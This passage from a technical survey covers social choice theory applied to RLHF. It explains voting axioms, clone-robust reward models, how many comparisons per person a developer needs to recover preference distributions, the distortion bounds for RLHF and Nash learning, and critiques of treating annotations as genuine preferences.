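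*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that every finite $\beta$ violates pairwise majority consistency, which here requires more probability for answers higher in the majority ranking. In the proof, 30% of people rank the answers ABC, 10% BCA, 30% CAB and 30% CBA. The majority ranking is C, A, B. But A's worst result is 30% (against C) and B's is 40%, so B gets more probability than A at every finite $\beta$.

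This failure comes from estimating first choices from pairwise data. The true shares are 60% for C, 30% for A and 10% for B, the same order as the majority ranking. A method that used them could therefore be exactly proportional and still satisfy the axiom.

The deeper conflict appears with only two answers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a rule that always chooses the majority's winner gives B no probability, so B's supporters get none of their 40% share. Kim and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can satisfy both requirements. Pairwise majority consistency is less strict, because a lottery that gives A 60% and B 40% still ranks A above B.

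With three answers, however, exact proportionality can conflict with the majority order too. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers ABC, 35% CBA and 25% BAC. Majorities prefer B to each of the others, but B has the fewest first choices, so proportionality gives it the lowest probability. A developer could follow the majority order and still give every answer some probability, but the probabilities would no longer match the shares of first choices.

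### The people and answers in a data set are samples

Ge and colleagues assume complete rankings, whereas Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) starts from a sample of person-issue pairs. It aims to make decisions that represent the whole population, including people and issues outside the sample. This makes social choice a statistical learning problem, in which the main question is how well conclusions from the sample generalize.

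Often only a few annotators judge each pair of responses. In MultiPref the number is four, so if the population is evenly split, the share of annotators who prefer a given response is typically 25 percentage points away from the true 50%. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same amount to the expected error of every set of reward models, so with enough pairs a developer can still tell which set is better.

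The answers are a sample too, and they may include the clones, or near-duplicates, that Conitzer and colleagues warned about. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a near-copy of an answer barely changes the rewards of the existing answers, and that the copy and the original get almost the same reward.

Standard RLHF fails this test because of its link to Borda count. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, all three have the same Borda score. Adding a near-copy of C puts B first and A last, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, because B gains an opponent that it usually beats and A gains one that it usually loses to.

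Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers in crowded regions. An answer's weight is the probability that it is the nearest answer in the data set to a random point in the space of possible answers. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If C and its copy each have half of C's old weight, the three-way tie returns. In a case study with one prompt and language models as annotators, near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

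The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change smoothly with an answer's features. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that it also depends on the developer's choice of features and distance measure. If the features place two answers close together but people see an important difference between them, the method will wrongly treat them as near-duplicates.

### What one comparison per person can reveal

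Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two annotators. Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik get around this problem in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (March 2026) by making stronger assumptions:

- The benefit each person gets from an answer follows the linear model.
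- Everyone's list of weights has length 1, so nobody has stronger preferences overall than anybody else.
- The developer can draw people at random from a large population, and they choose according to their weights without error. (An extension allows for errors when each person makes several comparisons.)
- For any direction in the space of features, the developer can find a prompt and two answers that differ in that direction.

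The last assumption is about as demanding as the even coverage of directions that Hollender and Kraiczy needed.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit. The developer asks each person about a random direction $q$ and records $q$ if the person prefers the answer on that side, or zero otherwise. For a person with weights $\theta$, the sideways parts of the recorded directions cancel out by symmetry, and the average is

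$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \ge 0\}\, q\big] = c_d\, \theta,$$

where $c_d$ is a known constant that depends only on the number of features $d$. Averaging over people and dividing by $c_d$ gives the population's average weights. These determine the average benefit of every answer, because benefits are weighted sums. To estimate the average weights to within $\varepsilon$, the developer needs a number of people proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$.

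But one comparison per person cannot show whether people are indifferent to an answer or evenly split between strong opposing views. For example, two populations might judge answers by two features. In the first population, half the people have weights close to (1, 0) and half close to (−1, 0), so they are split over feature 1. The second population is split over feature 2 in the same way. Half of the first population strongly likes an answer with features (1, 0) and the other half strongly dislikes it, while the second population hardly cares about it. Yet any single comparison splits both populations 50 to 50.

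Asking the same person twice tells the two populations apart. Suppose one comparison is in the direction (1, 0.5) and the other in the direction (1, −0.5):

| Population | Yes to comparison 1 | Yes to comparison 2 | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split over feature 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Split over feature 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The general theorem is that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. The proof uses moments, which are averages of products of weights. One comparison per person determines every moment with an odd number of weights. A product of an even number of weights can be split into two odd products, so each person's answers to two comparisons, taken together, determine its average. Together, the odd and even moments determine the distribution.

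A developer who knows the distribution can do more than maximise the average. They can subtract a penalty from the average for how unequally an answer benefits people. They can also choose a set of answers so that as many people as possible find one they like, which comes close to Overton pluralism.

Learning how much people's benefits vary is feasible, since the number of people needed again grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Learning finer detail may not be feasible. With 768 features and two comparisons per person, the paper's bound for products of three weights exceeds $10^{31}$ people. This is an upper limit and may be far too pessimistic, but so far the whole distribution has been shown to be identifiable only with unlimited data. Asking each person a single question about whether they *strongly* prefer an answer also identifies the distribution, for almost any definition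 of "strongly", but the number of people needed is unknown.

Developers typically keep no record of which annotator made which comparison. Their data are then no more informative than one comparison per person, even if each annotator made hundreds. An anonymous code for each annotator would link the comparisons without recording names or demographic details. Pairwise calibration works without such codes, but it needs several people to judge the same pair and cannot recover which comparisons came from the same person. Two opposite reward models built for the population split over feature 1 would be perfectly calibrated for the population split over feature 2, so a developer could end up offering a range of answers on an issue that hardly anyone cares about.

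## Whether voting axioms are the right test

A theorem that RLHF can break an axiom leaves open whether it does so in practice and whether that matters. Most critics discuss the use of voting theory in alignment generally, but Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) respond to Ge and colleagues by name in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

### Whether violations happen in practice

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it breaks nearly every axiom about majorities. Their answer is that developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair of answers, because that would double the cost. They assume that:

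- exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers to a prompt, though different annotators may judge different pairs;
- the comparisons may form cycles, even when they all come from one person;
- the reward model can give each answer any reward.

They prove that, under these conditions, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which requires that an answer come first if a majority prefers it to each other answer.

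If the labels fit a single ranking, rewards that follow that ranking with very large gaps bring the Bradley-Terry loss close to zero, while reversing even one pair adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If one answer wins all its comparisons, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so it ends up ranked first.

But when each pair gets only one label, the "majority" is the one person who judged it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator picks B 40% of the time, and RLHF then ranks B first. So the theorem shows that RLHF reproduces consistent labels, not that it follows the population's preferences. It also doesn't show that this consistency is why RLHF works well.

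Pareto optimality still fails under these conditions, but in a fairly harmless way. If the three labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, all three answers get the same reward, even though the only label comparing A with B ranks A higher.

Xiao and colleagues let every answer have its own reward, so their work does not refute the linear theorem. A linear model must give similar answers similar scores, so it pools labels from different pairs. Suppose each of the six answers in the earlier worked example had hundreds of almost identical copies, and a random annotator judged each pair once. About two thirds of the labels between the $a$ and $b$ groups would favour $a$, much as if everyone had voted on every pair. The best weights would again put $c'$ below $c$, although everyone prefers $c'$.

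Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental". For developers who collect several labels per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards. They present this as simpler than leximax Copeland, but it is simpler only because it ignores the linear constraint. Ge and colleagues had already shown that the same majority-based loss fails Pareto optimality for linear rewards.

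The axioms may also impose few requirements on large data sets. Pairwise majority consistency requires nothing if majorities form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that, even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is also easily lost. If each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring A, five annotators all prefer A 77% of the time, but a hundred all do so only 0.6% of the time.

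Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely, but reply that a method that violates the axiom ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in their own study. Anthropic, for example, has asked annotators to judge answers by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and with only three voters, unanimity is no longer rare. Hollender and Kraiczy also think the linear model is more realistic in this setting, because there is some evidence that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in their internal features.

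This restores the case for Pareto optimality but makes majority consistency less attractive. Majority consistency would require ranking an answer that is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest above one that is far less harmful, because the first is better on two of the three criteria.

### Axioms and average benefit

A developer who cares about average benefit can accept Pareto optimality, since an answer that everybody likes better also has a higher average, but they would not worry about a reversal as small as the one in the worked example. Majority consistency conflicts with this goal. If 60% of people get 0.1 more benefit from A and 40% get 0.9 more from B, the majority wants A but B has the higher average.

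Maximising the average also has an axiomatic defence, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) invokes. The economist John Harsanyi proved, roughly, that if individuals and society all follow the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual benefits. *The Sign Estimator* notes that the theorem is about gambles, whereas the paper's measure of benefit is about definite outcomes.

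The standard tool for judging voting rules by average benefit is distortion: the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit a method delivers from limited preference data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied it to RLHF. In their model, each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

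$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. This is Bradley-Terry again, but with separate benefits for each person.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $\beta = 5$. About 9% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 91% get nothing from A and 0.04 from every other answer. The minority picks A over another answer 99% of the time and the majority does so 45% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the other answers, even though its average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any of them.

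The method with the best guarantee is Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model and trains a language model to hold its own against any rival model. Without a penalty for leaving the original model, it produces a maximal lottery: probabilities $p$ for the answers such that, for any other probabilities $q$,

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\big[P(x \text{ beats } y) - P(y \text{ beats } x)\big] \ge 0.$$

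Nash learning chooses answers by a lottery, and no other way of choosing wins against it more often than it loses. In a symmetrical three-way Condorcet cycle, the lottery gives each answer a third of the probability. If one answer beats each of the others by a majority, it gets all the probability. Nash learning therefore satisfies Condorcet consistency, and it also does well on average benefit, though it can still leave a large minority with nothing.

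Its guarantee follows from the definition. People prefer Nash learning's answers to those of the best possible model at least half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that, if $U_N$ and $U^*$ are the two models' average benefits, this implies

$$\frac{U^*}{U_N} \le \frac{\beta/4}{\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}} - \frac{1}{2}}.$$

The right-hand side is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$ and about $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. No method can guarantee a better result from one comparison per person.

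| Method | Distortion with no penalty | Distortion when the model must stay near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | between about $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

The exponential result depends on an unusual data set. Suppose $\beta = 10$, and almost everybody gets a benefit of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. Two people in ten thousand benefit only from B. A beats B in 73% of their comparisons, but comparisons with C are so much more common that these have little effect on the rewards. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B's few supporters choose it so reliably that B loses slightly less often. RLHF therefore gives B a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never writes C and has to stay close to its old behaviour, training mostly moves it from A to B. The average benefit of B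 is about one five-hundredth of A's.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens if the training comparisons come from the original model's own output distribution. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, took up the question in a 2026 ICML paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They find that a version of RLHF that clips the rewards is nearly optimal when the comparisons come from that distribution. When the comparisons come from a different one, they find that some loss is unavoidable but moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. "Nearly optimal" presumably means close to the best any method can do with comparisons, since every method fails on the example with the 9% minority. The result is more reassuring for developers whose annotators judge fresh answers from the model in training than for those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

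A method can also do well on average but badly for particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not its subgroups. It asks whether a system with some information about its users could give several overlapping groups the same guarantee at once.

Two authors of the axioms paper, Ge and Vorobeychik, have adopted this test too. With Gregory Kehne, they studied distortion for linear preferences in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*. They assume that people rank answers without error, that features and weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and that each person's weights are a mixture of the available answers' features. For $d$ features, they give a deterministic rule with distortion of order $d^3$:

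1. For each feature, shortlist the answer with the highest value.
2. Choose the shortlisted answer that the most people rank above the rest of the shortlist.

Everyone has at least one feature with a weight of $1/d$ or more, and the assumption about mixtures ensures that some answer scores at least $1/d$ on that feature. Each person's favourite on the shortlist therefore gives them a benefit of at least $1/d^2$. The shortlist has at most $d$ answers, so the winner is the favourite of at least $1/d$ of the people. Its average benefit is then at least $1/d^3$, and no answer's average benefit can exceed 1.

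No deterministic rule can do better than order $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, but a randomised rule achieves order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible. With 768 features and ignoring constants, the guarantees are about 450 million for Ge and her co-authors' deterministic rule and 28 for the randomised one. Adding near-duplicate answers doesn't worsen these bounds, but the deterministic one is too weak to be useful. Ge's team also provides an algorithm that minimises the worst-case loss for a particular set of votes, which could do much better than the general bound.

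The numbers are much worse than those of Gölz and colleagues partly because exact rankings contain no information about strength of preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, people choose more reliably when their preference is stronger, so the developer can learn something about its strength from their mistakes. The result of a distortion test therefore depends heavily on how people make mistakes, which the developer also has to assume.

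### The step from rewards to answers

Ge and colleagues apply their axioms to the reward model, but users only see the language model's answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can satisfy an axiom without the resulting language model doing so. In the idealised version of RLHF, training gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\kappa r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability and $\kappa$ is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, the reward model correctly scores A one point higher, and the original model writes B 90% of the time. With $\kappa = 1$, the trained model still writes B 77% of the time. With $\kappa = 10$, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time. The reward model passes the test in both cases, but most users get the worse answer in one of them.

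The order of the rewards still matters, because this kind of training raises the odds of response A relative to response B only if A has the higher reward. If everyone prefers A but B has the higher reward, training makes the language model more likely to choose B over A than it was before.

Researchers can also write axioms for the language model's probabilities, as Kim and colleagues did for proportional influence. Xiao and colleagues propose "preference matching", which requires the model to use probabilities whose ratios match the votes on every pair of answers, if such probabilities exist. If people split 60–40 between two answers, the model should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Matching probabilities exist only if a single Bradley-Terry model fits the population's votes exactly, and in that case converting RLHF's rewards directly into probabilities produces them.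 RLHF fails another axiom from Xiao and colleagues, which requires fairness between groups whose preferences no single reward can represent.

Elections also differ from RLHF in ways that make the axioms hard to transfer. Dai and Fleisig described these differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), which appeared shortly before Ge and colleagues' paper and so is not a reply to it. Voters usually choose from a fixed list of candidates, and social choice theory often assumes that they rank all of them. Annotators see only a few of the endless possible answers, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged.

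Linear social choice partly addresses this, since a list of weights can score any new answer. But the axioms cover only the answers in the data. In the worked example, leximax Copeland returns the majority's ranking, and the weights (1, 2.1) produce that ranking. The majority's own weights, (1, 4), would score a new answer $p$ with features (0, 0.3) at 1.2 and a new answer $q$ with features (1, 0) at 1. The minority's weights, (−1, 0), would score them at 0 and −1. Everyone therefore prefers $p$, but the weights (1, 2.1) rank $q$ higher, scoring $p$ at 0.63 and $q$ at 1. A rule that satisfies Pareto optimality on the training answers can therefore violate it on new ones.

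Dai and Fleisig define unanimity for unseen answers as well, but with a margin. If everyone prefers one answer to another by more than the margin, its reward must be higher by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the reversal in the worked example would not violate this condition, because both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$ by only 0.01. However, developers would have to put everyone's preferences on a common scale, which they cannot do from rankings alone.

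Dai and Fleisig see no clear equivalent for some other voting axioms, such as avoiding ties. They consider strategic voting less pressing when there are so many options. They want developers to use axioms alongside distortion and accuracy on new answers.

### Whether annotations express preferences

All these tests assume that an annotator's choice reveals what the annotator wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question asked months apart. People often make up a preference on the spot, or answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One person could take "helpful" to mean informative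 and another could take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could apply their own meaning consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the consistency of annotators in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any sizeable group would reverse some close votes, so the more important finding is that the inconsistency is biased in a particular direction.

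Random answers affect the two axioms differently. If 60% of people prefer A and 30% of annotators answer at random, A's expected share falls only to 57%, so a large sample still finds the right majority. But a single random answer has an even chance of breaking a unanimous vote. Errors that favor one side are worse, because they can reverse a majority, and no voting rule can detect this from the votes alone.

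Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotations, especially those about clear differences in quality, express real preferences. They want developers to repeat questions, vary the wording and check for consistency before combining the answers. This would improve the input to a voting rule without replacing the rule. However, a developer who removes inconsistent annotators is also deciding whose preferences count.

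Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the goal of combining preferences. They argue that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out, and that a combined preference may be neither good for people nor morally acceptable. They also object that current methods confuse judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. An annotator who marks an answer as less harmful may not prefer it overall.

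They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, so no single ranking would have to represent all of humanity.

But people disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues note that a written constitution for an AI model itself combines people's views on principles, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer agreement to a vote, but the parties need some way to decide if negotiations fail. Voting theory would then be useful for choosing the standards, even if it were no longer used to rank individual answers.

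### What Ge and colleagues claim for the axioms

Ge and colleagues offer their theoretical model as a way for researchers and engineers to compare methods. They do not claim to have a method that performs better.

They also acknowledge that people cannot rank every answer, which makes their own rule harder to use. As an alternative to sampling, they suggest fitting separate weights to each person's comparisons, using those weights to predict that person's full ranking, and then applying the voting rule to the predicted rankings. Any mistakes in the predictions would carry over into the vote.

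Ge and colleagues also do not present leximax Copeland as the only reasonable choice. A variant that starts from the number of first-place votes satisfies separability, which leximax Copeland does not. They leave open which other combinations of axioms a linear rule can satisfy. Developers would still have to decide which axioms matter for their system.
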